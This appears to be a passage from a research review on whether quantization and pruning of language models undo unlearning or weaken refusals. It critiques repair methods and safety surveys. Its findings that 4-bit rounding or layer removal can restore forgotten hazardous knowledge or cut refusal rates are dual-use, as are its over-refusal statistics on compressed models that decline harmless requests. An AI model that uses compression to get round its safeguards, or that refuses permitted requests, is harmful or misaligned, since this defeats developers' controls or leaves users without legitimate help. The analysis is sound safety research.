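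The lower retain scores make SURE look somewhat more harmful than it is. Without SURE, rounding returned the models most of the way to the target, which repaired some of the damage from unlearning. With SURE, the two KL models lost 11 and 14.5 points on the retain set when rounded, about what the target loses (16.4). But even the best retain score with SURE, 46.2, is well below the quantized retrained model's 62.0. The model that scored 46.2 also got nothing right on TriviaQA, a test of general factual questions. Zhang and colleagues had warned that a high learning rate on the retain set could bias a model towards that data.

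On the news articles, SURE made models forget less at full precision, but the forgetting survived 4-bit quantization. Adding SURE to NPO with retain training raised the verbatim score from 0.3 to 23.4 at full precision and lowered it from 33.2 to 21.1 at 4 bits. The retrained model, which is the ideal, scores 20.8 and 18.5, so by this measure the SURE model was close to it at both precisions. However, the SURE model's privacy leakage was still −99.5, and its full-precision retain score was only 33.7, against 55.2 for the target model.

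The choice of modules seems to matter more for utility than for forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights at the higher rate, the retain score on the novels fell to 1.6 or less for three of the four methods. The exception was again NPO with retain training, which scored higher on the retain set when all the weights were trained (54.2) than when only the selected modules were (46.1). It also forgot more facts with all the weights trained, but did worse on general tests. They reported these results only at full precision.

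SURE's success fits the rounding account even if rounding doesn't cancel small updates outright. In the earlier example, about five weights in a row of 4,096 change bins, and that number typically varies by chance by about two, or 45%. If updates are ten times larger, about 49 weights change bins and the typical variation is seven, or 14%. Rounding therefore preserves the larger update more faithfully, even if it shrinks neither update on average. A larger update also moves the model further from the target, so a rounding error of the same size is less likely to undo the forgetting. The sharpness account would predict that too, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved.

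### Adapters merged before rounding

Abitante and colleagues unlearn with LoRA adapters. Before rounding, they merge each adapter's two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, into the frozen weight matrix *W*:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* limits how many independent patterns the update can contain, and α scales its size. They argue that this restriction protects the model's general abilities and so permits a higher learning rate, here 0.0001 or 0.0007. They also say that it concentrates the update, which is true of the number of patterns but not of the number of weights, because the product generally changes every entry of *W* and they put adapters on all the linear layers. Any increase in the size of a typical weight change must therefore come from the learning rate or the scaling.

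The main problem with the experiment is that its baseline models don't recover the forgotten material when quantized. Abitante and colleagues unlearned the MUSE data with the same four regularized methods, training all the weights, and rounded the models to 4 bits. Of the 16 scores for the forgotten wording and facts, 13 fell, two stayed at zero and one rose by one point. They attribute the quantized models' worse scores to the loss of small updates, but most of the decline is in general ability and memorization together, as one would expect from ordinary rounding damage.

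Some of these models had forgotten very little. On the news, gradient ascent with retain training left a verbatim score of 52.2, against 56.9 for the target model. On the novels, both gradient ascent methods had a verbatim score of 0.0 at full precision, did well on the retain set (68.7 and 62.1), and still scored 0.0 at 4 bits, so weak forgetting doesn't explain those results. Zhang and colleagues found that verbatim scores recovered to 17.9 and 75.6 with the same two methods. Full-parameter unlearning can therefore survive 4-bit rounding without any repair, and training settings probably explain why the two sets of results differ.

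The adapters improved some models. With gradient ascent and KL on the novels, they lowered the knowledge score from 34.6 to 0.0 at full precision, and it stayed at 0.0 after rounding. The verbatim score was 0.1 and the retain score was 50.3, close to the quantized target's 51.1. This is one of the best combinations of forgetting and utility in these papers, although a model that had never read the novels would have a knowledge score above zero.

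On the news data, the adapters made NPO with retain training forget less: its verbatim score at 4 bits was 37.8 with adapters and 23.9 without them. The adapters improved utility more consistently than forgetting. For the same method on the novels, rounding lowered the retain-set score by 9.9 points without adapters and by only 1.6 with them. This is useful for shipping a 4-bit model, but it does little to explain why unlearning fails in other experiments.

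### QUAIL's margin on output scores

Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, tries to make the update large enough by penalizing small changes in the model's output. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. For text in the forget set, QUAIL measures how far each logit has moved from its value in the original model. A logit that has moved by *d* has a penalty of max(0, 0.5 − *d*), and the training loss includes the average penalty over the vocabulary. For example, a logit that has moved by 0.2 has a penalty of 0.3. The average penalty reaches zero once every logit has moved by at least 0.5.

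Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit, so such a change doesn't have to move any weight across a bin edge, contrary to what Mishra and Mehreen argue. No calculation connects the margin of 0.5 to the width of a weight bin, either. A model can also satisfy the penalty without forgetting anything by adding 0.5 to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Mishra and Mehreen say in their abstract that QUAIL preserves forgetting under 4-bit quantization, but their results table doesn't support this. Without QUAIL's penalty, gradient ascent with retain training had a 4-bit verbatim score of 24.4 on the news text. With the penalty, nine of the ten settings they tried scored higher, up to 37.0, and the tenth scored 24.2. The quantized target model scored 36.2, so several of the QUAIL models had kept or regained almost all of the text that the target model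 can still reproduce at 4 bits.

At 16 bits, the highlighted setting had a privacy leakage of nearly zero, which is ideal, but after 4-bit rounding it was −99.8. The model had also kept most of its knowledge at 16 bits, scoring 54.7 on questions about the articles, against 64.4 for the target.

A second test used tweets labelled as true or false. The memorization score was 16.2 before unlearning and 17.7 after gradient ascent with retain training, so there was no forgetting for quantization to reverse. Mishra and Mehreen don't report whether the penalty moved more weights into new bins. That measurement would have tested their explanation directly, even though the repair failed.

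### MANSU: a minimum size for each update

Sadhu and colleagues accept that updates spread over the whole model will be small, so they try to make larger updates in fewer places. Their method, MANSU, first looks for the layers that produce the hazardous answers. For 50 questions, it compares the model's internal signals when the prompt contains the right answer and when it contains a wrong one, and estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference. For Llama 3.1 8B and the biology questions, it selects the feed-forward parts of five layers, which hold about 11% of the model's weights.

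MANSU then runs gradient ascent on those layers alone. It skips the weights that matter most for the retained data, and a KL penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to the original. After training, if a weight has changed by less than a set minimum, called the floor, MANSU increases the change to that minimum in the same direction.

The floor largely determines how far each weight moves, so training in effect sets only the direction. Training lasts at most 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, and the optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so training alone should move a weight by about 0.00003 at most. The floor is 0.00084, which is 28 times larger and about 9% of the average weight in those layers.

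One passage in the appendix instead describes the last step as resetting small changes to zero. With these training settings, that would cancel the unlearning entirely, so the code presumably performs the enlargement described in the main text.

Sadhu and colleagues say the floor guarantees that each update survives quantization, but the floor is narrower than every NF4 bin, and only a shift at least as wide as a bin is certain to move every weight out of it. With the typical scale the paper gives, the narrowest bin is about 0.0012 wide, and the widest of the inner bins is about 0.0036. If weights lie evenly within each bin, a shift of 0.00084 moves only 70% of the weights in the narrowest bin to a new level, and 24% of those in the widest inner bin.

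The paper acknowledges that its margin gives up the strict guarantee, and that the guarantee covers only weights near zero, which it puts at 65% of the total. That share is too high given the average absolute weight the paper reports, 0.60 on NF4's scale of −1 to 1. If 65% of the weights were within 0.08 of zero, the average couldn't exceed 0.40, even if all the others were at −1 or 1. NF4 is designed to give each of its 16 levels a similar number of weights, so the true share near zero is probably closer to an eighth.

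MANSU may still work even though its guarantee fails, because an update can survive on average without moving every weight to a new level, and its scores did not recover after quantization. On the biology questions, unlearning lowered Llama's accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%, and NF4 quantization lowered it further to 39.0%. Accuracy also fell after quantization in the other seven tests on the two 8-billion-weight models. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as quantization strengthening the erasure, but rounding often lowers accuracy anyway, and they did not quantize the original models for comparison.

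The version without the floor is the real test of the theory, and it didn't recover either. After quantization, its accuracy on the biology questions went from 51.3% to 50.5%. On chemistry and cybersecurity it rose by 0.4 and 0.3 points, about one question in 300. Sadhu and colleagues also ran MANSU on randomly chosen layers. The model forgot less, but its accuracy still fell by 2.4 points after quantization. If unlearning needs neither the floor nor the right layers to survive quantization, these experiments can't show that either one makes it survive.

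MANSU applies the floor after saving the trained model, and it saves only models that have lost at most 8 points on MMLU. The version without the floor should therefore meet that limit, but its MMLU accuracy is 13 points below the original model's. The two versions probably come from different training runs, in which case comparing them doesn't isolate the floor's effect.

With MANSU, Llama lost only 3 points on MMLU, but this is a favorable test because the KL penalty used MMLU questions to keep the model close to the original. Accuracy on the retained biology questions fell 24 points, from 76.3% to 52.3%, compared with a 33-point drop on the forgotten ones. Ordinary NPO did almost as well on the same model, with 44.3% accuracy on the forgotten questions, 42.3% after NF4 quantization, and MMLU accuracy one point lower than MANSU's.

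### DurableUn-SAF: unlearning with simulated rounding

Khan and Sohel start from the sharpness account. Their method, DurableUn-SAF (for sharpness-aware forgetting), tries to make the model forget at its exact weights and at the rounded ones too. It minimizes

$$-L_f(\theta)-\alpha L_f(Q(\theta))+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

where L_f and L_r are the prediction losses on the forget and retain sets and *Q* rounds the weights to 4 bits. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The method therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds the weights to compute the loss but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. The first 100 of 300 training steps are ordinary gradient ascent, after which α rises to its full value.

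This is closer to quantization-aware training than to a general search for flat regions, because it prepares the model for one particular rounding. These are the results on TOFU, in percent, as α grows.

| α | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy, simulated 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

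Khan and Sohel certify a model as durable if its forget accuracy is at most about 5% at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The models with α at 1.5 or more pass, but their accuracy is as low on the authors they should retain as on the ones they should forget. Unconstrained gradient ascent would pass the same test by destroying the model. On the MUSE news data, the certified model had a retain accuracy of 3.6%. Khan and Sohel call the method an existence proof and not a system ready for use. That is fair about its limits, but showing that quantization doesn't restore a badly damaged model doesn't tell us much about unlearning.

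The same objection applies to the extra test, where 50 steps of training on general instructions restored forgotten answers in the other methods' models but not in this one. Khan and Sohel suggest setting α to 1 for practical use, but at full precision that model correctly answers 27.5% of the questions it was meant to forget, so it mainly forgets when rounded.

From these results they propose a trilemma in which no method can combine forget accuracy of at most 5%, retain accuracy of at least 50% and 4-bit forget accuracy of at most 5%. Results in their own appendix show that this limit is not structural. SalUn met all three conditions in one run with its original settings, scoring 1.3%, 56.4% and 4.4%. Two more runs with other random seeds missed the last condition by 0.5 and 0.6 points.

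The theoretical argument for the trilemma doesn't establish it either. Khan and Sohel show that if unlearning raises the forget loss a lot while moving the weights only a little, the loss must be steep somewhere along the way. They conclude that rounding must cause recovery, but a steep slope only limits how much the loss could change for a given movement. How much it does change, and whether it rises or falls, depends on the direction in which rounding moves the weights.

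The tension they describe is plausible for weak methods and small updates. It is also specific to simulated rounding of adapters, since the ordinary methods didn't recover in the test with merged weights and real NF4.

### Which account the repairs favour

The best evidence favours larger updates. In the cleanest experiment, by Yuan and Yuan, keeping the small weight changes that the training code had discarded almost eliminated recovery. SURE fits that result. So do Khan and Sohel's SalUn runs, although they weren't meant to test update size. In those runs, training harder reduced recovery without making the model less useful. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and 300 steps, simulated 4-bit rounding raised average forget accuracy from 0.9% to 10.0%. At twice the rate and with 500 steps, it rose only from 3.3% to 5.2%, and average retain accuracy was six points higher.

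This supports the rounding account's practical claim, that larger updates help, more than its explanation, that rounding cancels small ones. Larger updates should also help if rounding makes small ones noisier or pushes a model out of a narrow region. Adding noise the size of the 4-bit rounding error to a SURE model and its ordinary counterpart would help separate these explanations. If noise restored as much forgotten knowledge in the ordinary model as rounding does, cancellation couldn't be the main cause.

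The repairs give the sharpness account little independent support, because DurableUn-SAF became robust by losing nearly everything. That is evidence against this way of training, but flatter solutions could still help. The repairs give the suppression account no more support. If it were correct, removing the right circuit should matter for surviving quantization, but MANSU's forgetting also survived when the layers were chosen at random.

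The adapter model with gradient ascent and KL combined forgetting, utility and robustness on the novels, and SalUn did so in one run on TOFU, but neither result is general. On the news, the same adapter method had forgotten little to begin with, and its 4-bit verbatim score was 41.7. SURE stopped the recovery of wording on both MUSE corpora but lost too much on the retain set. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports forgetting that largely withstood 4-bit rounding on both corpora. Its method, though not originally a repair for quantization, is at least as promising on forgetting as the methods designed to withstand quantization.

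## Benchmark surveys of refusal and safety in quantized models

Surveys of quantized models have found no consistent weakening of refusals. Quantization might be expected to weaken them because it can bring back unlearned text, and refusal training, like unlearning, changes a model's weights after its original training. At 8 bits, average refusal rates stay about the same. At 4 bits, some quantized models refuse less often than the original, some refuse more often, and many hardly change. At 2 or 3 bits, safety usually gets worse, but so does the model's ability to write coherent replies.

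Most of these results come from small models, and weaknesses in the tests could hide real changes or create false ones. The results still show that neither the number of bits nor the score on ordinary benchmarks determines how a quantized model will respond to harmful requests.

### The main surveys

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first broad surveys of safety in quantized models. It scored the models from 0 to 100 on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers eight topics, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. The survey's refusal rate is unusual because any reply outside the expected set of answers counts as a refusal.

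Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) used newer models and harder questions in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model was to refuse each question in an existing safety test. They then dropped questions with an estimate below 50% and removed poor ones by hand, which left 1,067.

Surveys from 2026 focus on model copies that people can run on their own devices. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized copies of six models, most of them in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models meant for phones, vehicles and other local hardware. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared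 safety with other abilities in two small models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three small models with controls that the other surveys lack.

| Survey | Models | Quantization | Main safety test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three with 13 billion weights | GPTQ and AWQ at 8, 4 and 3 bits | DecodingTrust | The benchmark's own scoring |
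| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | AWQ, QUIK and QUIP# at 4 bits; QUIP# and AQLM at 2 | 1,067 sensitive questions | Gemma 2 27B, five linguists |
| Kadadekar | Six, 1 to 7 billion | GGUF from 8 to 2 bits; AWQ and GPTQ at 4 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Keywords, Gemma 3 12B, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Li and colleagues (edge study) | Six, 1 to 8 billion | bitsandbytes at 8 bits and NF4 | 100 harmful requests | Nine keywords and phrases |
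| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B and 1.7B | 8-bit, 4-bit and AWQ | 300 or 450 SORRY-Bench requests | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Kaya | Three, 3 to 4 billion | 8-bit and several 4-bit formats | 562 harmful requests, 400 jailbreaks | Qwen 2.5 14B, one human |

### At 8 bits

The surveys show fairly consistently that 8-bit quantization has little effect on average. Hong and colleagues found no drop of 3 points or more on any of their measures. Refusal rates in Kadadekar's four 8-bit GGUF copies changed by at most 2.6 points. After correcting for the number of tests, Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit copy.

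Agnihotri and colleagues found similar results. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 14.7% at full precision to 13.3% at 8 bits, a difference of four requests out of 300. The smaller model's rate rose from 56.7% to 59.8%, a difference of 14 requests out of 450. Tests of this size can rule out a large change but not one of a few percentage points.

### At 4 bits

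Kharinaev and colleagues found that the best 4-bit method for one model could be the worst for another. The table gives the percentage of replies that their judge rated safe. It also includes a copy of Llama with its refusals deliberately removed, which shows how low the score can go.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
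| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| 16-bit, refusals removed | 63.3 | – |

QUIK, which leaves some important values unquantized, had no measurable effect on Llama but lowered Mistral's score by 8.4 points. Even the worst 4-bit Llama copy's score fell only about 29% as much as that of the copy without refusals.

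Kadadekar reports much larger drops. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 61.8 points with AWQ and 68.2 points with GPTQ, while its score for the quality of ordinary answers rose by about 8 points. Kadadekar calls a quantized copy a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points and its quality score falls by no more than 2. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies met this definition. The refusal rates of all six copies in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, changed by at most 2.7 points according to the judge model.

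Rounding may not have caused all of the drop. The AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF copies ran in different software, which may format a conversation differently, and rounding alone would rarely improve answers by 8 points. The largest drops probably come from keyword matching, because they don't match the judge's labels, which changed by at most 56.8 points for AWQ copies and 51.4 for GPTQ copies. Still, a change of more than 50 points by the judge's count is too large to dismiss.

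Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B but got different results. Kadadekar found that the model's refusal rate fell by 22.7 points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. Kaya found that AWQ had no significant effect on how often the model complied with jailbreaks, and that GPTQ lowered its compliance rate by 5.2 points. The surveys used different prompts and different software, so it's hard to say which explains the gap. Both found little change with Q4_K_M.

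With a plainer 4-bit format, Kaya found a clear drop in harmful compliance in one model and a clear rise in another. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreaks at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen 2.5 3B didn't change significantly on the jailbreaks, but it produced more harmful text when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, according to the judge model. Human labels showed a larger but less certain increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). A third model, Qwen 3 4B, didn't change significantly on either test.

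The other 4-bit results are also mixed. Hong and colleagues found that none of Llama 2 13B Chat's topic scores fell by 5 points or more, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ. For Qwen 3 4B, Agnihotri and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding but fell to 11.0% with AWQ. Chance could explain either change. Compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7% with plain rounding, and chance is a less likely explanation for that increase.

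The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than quantization does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests. Their refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a larger difference than quantization caused in any of them. In this study too, accuracy was a poor guide to refusals. At 4 bits, Qwen 2.5 7B kept its accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions better than any other model, but its refusals were less robust.

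### At 2 and 3 bits

The clearest failure at 3 bits was Llama 2 13B Chat quantized with GPTQ. Hong and colleagues report that its toxicity score worsened by about 50 points, although its MMLU accuracy fell by only about 8. It answered around 80% of the toxicity prompts, while less compressed versions answered between 10% and 60%. It also stopped following instructions about answer format, so it had probably become worse at following instructions in general, not just at refusing. AWQ at 3 bits avoided this collapse, and its largest drop was about 10 points, on the fairness score.

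In the survey by Kharinaev and colleagues, human assessors rated 90.6% of Llama's replies safe at full precision and 78.8% when the model was quantized to 2 bits with QUIP#. About half of this drop came from unsafe replies, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Most of the rest came from gibberish or repeated text, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The measured damage therefore depends on whether a test counts only unsafe replies (6 points) or every reply not rated safe (12 points).

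Kharinaev and colleagues conclude that vector quantization, which rounds small groups of weights together, is the safest choice at 2 bits. But both 2-bit methods they tested, AQLM and QUIP#, are of this type, so the results don't compare it with other types of quantization. AQLM was safer than QUIP# on both models.

In Kadadekar's GGUF copies, the refusal rate by the judge's labels changed by at most 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 points at 2 bits. The 3-bit maximum casts doubt on one of the nine hidden dangers, a 3-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B with a listed drop of 13.6 points, because the copy would not have reached the 10-point threshold by the judge's labels.

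### Individual answers change more than averages

Two models can have the same refusal rate but refuse different requests. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied this effect on ordinary benchmarks. They call an answer a flip if it changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Across seven tasks, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by no more than 2%, but five of them typically flipped between 5% and 13.6% of answers. The sixth, GPTQ at 8 bits, flipped almost none.

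Dutta and colleagues use the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices, to explain why right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips cancel out. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance was more likely to change its wrong answers. This offsets the fact that any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer on a four-option test becomes right only if it lands on the one correct option.

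When Llama 2 13B was quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, about 6% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones changed. At those rates, on a test of 1,000 questions with half answered correctly, 30 right answers would become wrong and 70 wrong answers would change. If 30 of those 70 became right, accuracy would stay at 50% even though 60 answers had switched between right and wrong.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in tests of social bias. They ran 50 quantized copies of ten models on 13 datasets. Where the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers still switched between biased and unbiased. The 21% comes from one dataset of multi-turn conversations, for which another model judged the replies, and two multiple-choice datasets had rates of 13% to 14%. (Heavy pruning may cause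 more such changes, as Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, argue.)

Uncertain answers were again the most likely to change. On most datasets, fewer than 2% of confident answers changed, compared with 10% to 20% of highly uncertain ones. Four to six times as many answers changed in 4-bit copies as in 8-bit copies. The changes did not always cancel out within each social group. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

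Quantization also adds some refusals and removes others. Li and colleagues report the percentage of requests on which quantization changed the outcome and the percentage on which the model stopped refusing. If both are percentages of all 100 requests, subtracting the second from the first gives the number of refusals gained.

| Model | 8-bit: refusals lost / gained | NF4: refusals lost / gained |
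|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 |

Across the six models Li and colleagues tested, NF4 quantization added 46 refusals and removed 34. This suggests that quantization strengthened safeguards on average, contrary to their conclusion that compression systematically degrades them. Llama 3.2 1B, which they describe as severely degraded, had a net gain of 11 refusals. Some of the added refusals may not be real, because the keyword test is crude, but the same test identified the lost refusals, so those are uncertain too.

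Quantizing a model unavoidably changes how it responds to some requests. When Kaya ran the same full-precision model twice, the replies were identical, so the software itself added no randomness. With 8-bit copies, the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of requests, though the overall rate did not change significantly. With 4-bit copies, the label changed on 8% to 19%. A single request that a 4-bit copy answers and the original refuses is therefore poor evidence that quantization weakened refusals in general. It can still matter a great deal if the request is dangerous, because a developer who checked that request on the original can't assume that a compressed copy will also refuse it.

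### Problems with measurement

Keyword tests are the least reliable way to count refusals. The edge study's keyword list includes "illegal" and "harmful", so a reply that gives harmful help along with a warning can count as a refusal. In Kadadekar's survey, the keyword count and the judge model differed by 65 points on one 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B. The survey's two judge models agreed on about 90% of labels, but they may share some errors.

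Judge models can also miss many harmful replies. On the test with supplied openings, Kaya's judge rated 21.1% of Qwen 2.5 3B's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labelling. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as the model began to comply, and the judge tended to rate a reply harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. The human figures are also uncertain because Kaya was the only labeller.

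Incoherent replies can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Agnihotri and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding raised compliance in Qwen 3 1.7B from 56.7% to 77.6% and the share of highly repetitive replies from 3.1% to 42%. The 4-bit figures add up to almost 120%, so at least 19% of replies must have counted as both. Some of these may have given real help before they began repeating, but harmful help probably rose by less than the 21-point increase in compliance.

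Multiple-choice safety tests can completely fail to measure refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and a copy with its refusals removed both scored 73.9% on one such test, SafetyBench. The test measures whether a model recognizes the safe option, which the model can do without refusing anything.

Few surveys check for over-refusal, so their results don't show whether a higher refusal rate is an improvement. The 4-bit Llama model in Kaya's study complied with fewer jailbreaks, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of bias. Of 50 quantized configurations, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original, but 20 of those 26 also declined more questions that they should have answered.

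Most surveys also test only one quantized copy of each model per method. Hong and colleagues repeated their 3-bit and 4-bit tests with three different samples of calibration text. With GPTQ, fairness and ethics scores varied by more than 5 points at 4 bits, and some scores varied by as much as 15 at 3 bits. A difference of a few points between two methods could therefore come from the calibration text rather than the methods.

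### Does rounding return a chat model towards its base?

A chat model starts as a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and is then trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. If rounding the weights to 4 bits cancelled part of this chat training, as it may cancel part of unlearning, the model should behave more like its base. It should refuse less often and get worse at other things it learned in chat training, such as following instructions about format.

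Some results fit this prediction. The 3-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 2 13B Chat lost both its refusals and its ability to follow instructions, although ordinary damage to the model could also have caused this. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3, rounding to 8 bits removed much of a newly trained style of dialogue, which shows that rounding can reverse fine-tuning when the weights start at values the format can represent. The lower refusal rates of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies also fit.

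But the prediction fails for many other copies. Kaya's 4-bit Llama model became more likely to refuse both jailbreaks and similar harmless requests, though a return to the base model should make it refuse less. Most 8-bit copies and many 4-bit ones didn't change much in either direction.

Kaya also tested whether any disturbance as large as the 4-bit rounding error would have the same effect on refusals. The same experiment on unlearned models would help separate the theories of why rounding undoes unlearning. Kaya made six copies of each model with random errors of that size, some by shuffling the real errors within small blocks of weights and some by drawing new errors from a bell curve. Other copies had the real errors reversed in sign, halved or doubled. The table shows changes in harmful compliance, in points, on the test where each model had shifted.

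| Change to the weights | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Random errors had an average effect close to zero, so a general sensitivity to errors of that size doesn't explain the two shifts. The direction of the shifts depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors. Larger errors in the same pattern had larger effects, and reversing their signs seemed to reverse the effect, though neither reversed result was significant on its own. But the random copies of Llama varied widely, from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and six copies give only a rough idea of how much random errors can change the result.

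This partly fits the rounding account, since errors must form a particular pattern to cancel an earlier update. But in Llama the pattern strengthened refusals, so cancellation can't generally explain how quantization affects refusals, though it might explain the shift in Qwen.

The refusal direction is a pattern in a model's activations that differs between harmful and harmless requests and strongly affects whether the model refuses. Kadadekar found that this direction was nearly the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy as in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means identical), even in the copies that refused far less often. Quantization had changed those copies' responses without erasing what the models had learned about harmful requests.

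The analogy with unlearning probably fails because the two kinds of training have different goals. To recover a passage from Harry Potter, an unlearned model has to produce one specific text, which it can do only if its weights still contain the knowledge. A small change in a chat model's first few words can switch it from refusing to complying, or the reverse. Chat training may also change the weights more than unlearning does, in which case rounding would preserve more of its effect.

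None of these surveys compared a quantized chat model with its own base model, which would test the analogy directly. Researchers could also calculate how much of the weight change from chat training survives quantization, as a share of the original change from the base model. A share near 0 would support the analogy, and a share near 1 would suggest that refusals change for some other reason.

### Quantization designed to preserve refusals

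Several groups have tried to keep refusals intact during quantization or restore them afterwards. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization method it tested made models less safe, and that post-training quantization reduced safety more than methods that include training. It adjusts the quantized model to restore the original model's level of safety. Wee and colleagues' *Safety-preserving PTQ via contrastive alignment loss* (2025) builds the safety goal into post-training quantization, and *Q-realign* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines quantization with a new round of safety training.

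*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a lighter repair, strengthening the refusal direction in a compressed model, and reports greater safety without statistically significant downsides. However, in Kaya's measurements, 4-bit rounding reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's activity along the refusal direction by 0.80 and another 4-bit format reduced it by 0.61, but only the first made the model comply more often. Restoring the direction might therefore not restore the refusals, and strengthening it too much could make the model refuse harmless requests.

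A developer may already have the safety data and training hardware for these repairs, but a user who converts a downloaded model with one command usually has neither. The simplest alternative is to use more bits. An 8-bit copy takes up about twice as much memory as a 4-bit one, but it requires no safety training or extra data. A different 4-bit format may also be enough. Q4_K_M uses about half a bit more per weight than the plain format in Kaya's main tests, and it caused no significant shift in either of the models that had changed with the plain format.

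## Experiments on refusal after pruning and low-rank compression

Pruning has weakened refusals in some experiments and strengthened them in others, mostly because researchers removed different weights. Small chat models refused far fewer unsafe requests after researchers removed whole layers. One chat model with thorough safety training refused slightly more jailbreaks after researchers removed a small share of its attention weights. Refusals increased most after pruning designed to make models safer, and most of those models also refused more harmless requests.

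The choice of weights matters more in pruning than in quantization, because quantization changes almost every weight. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko note in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) that refusals can depend on a small share of a model's weights. Two pruned copies of the same size may therefore refuse at very different rates.

### Layer removal in small models

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed the layers whose output differed least from their input in four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed two of 16 layers from each of Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2 1.7B, and seven of 28 from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The original models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe requests, while the pruned models refused between 29% and 51%.

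Besides losing their refusals, these models kept at most 7% of their original scores on school mathematics and on function calling, which requires a correctly formatted request to another program. The refusal test searches the first 300 characters of a reply for 27 stock phrases, so it would count gibberish as a failure to refuse. Dhoka and colleagues checked it against 240 hand-labelled replies and found 92% agreement, but they didn't check whether the replies to unsafe requests were harmful.

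Qwen also seems to have become less likely to refuse both unsafe and harmless requests after pruning. The original refused 97% of the unsafe requests and 51% of the harmless ones. The pruned model refused somewhere between 29% and 51% of the unsafe requests. Its balanced score, which averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, was about 58%, so it must have refused only about 12% to 34% of the harmless requests.

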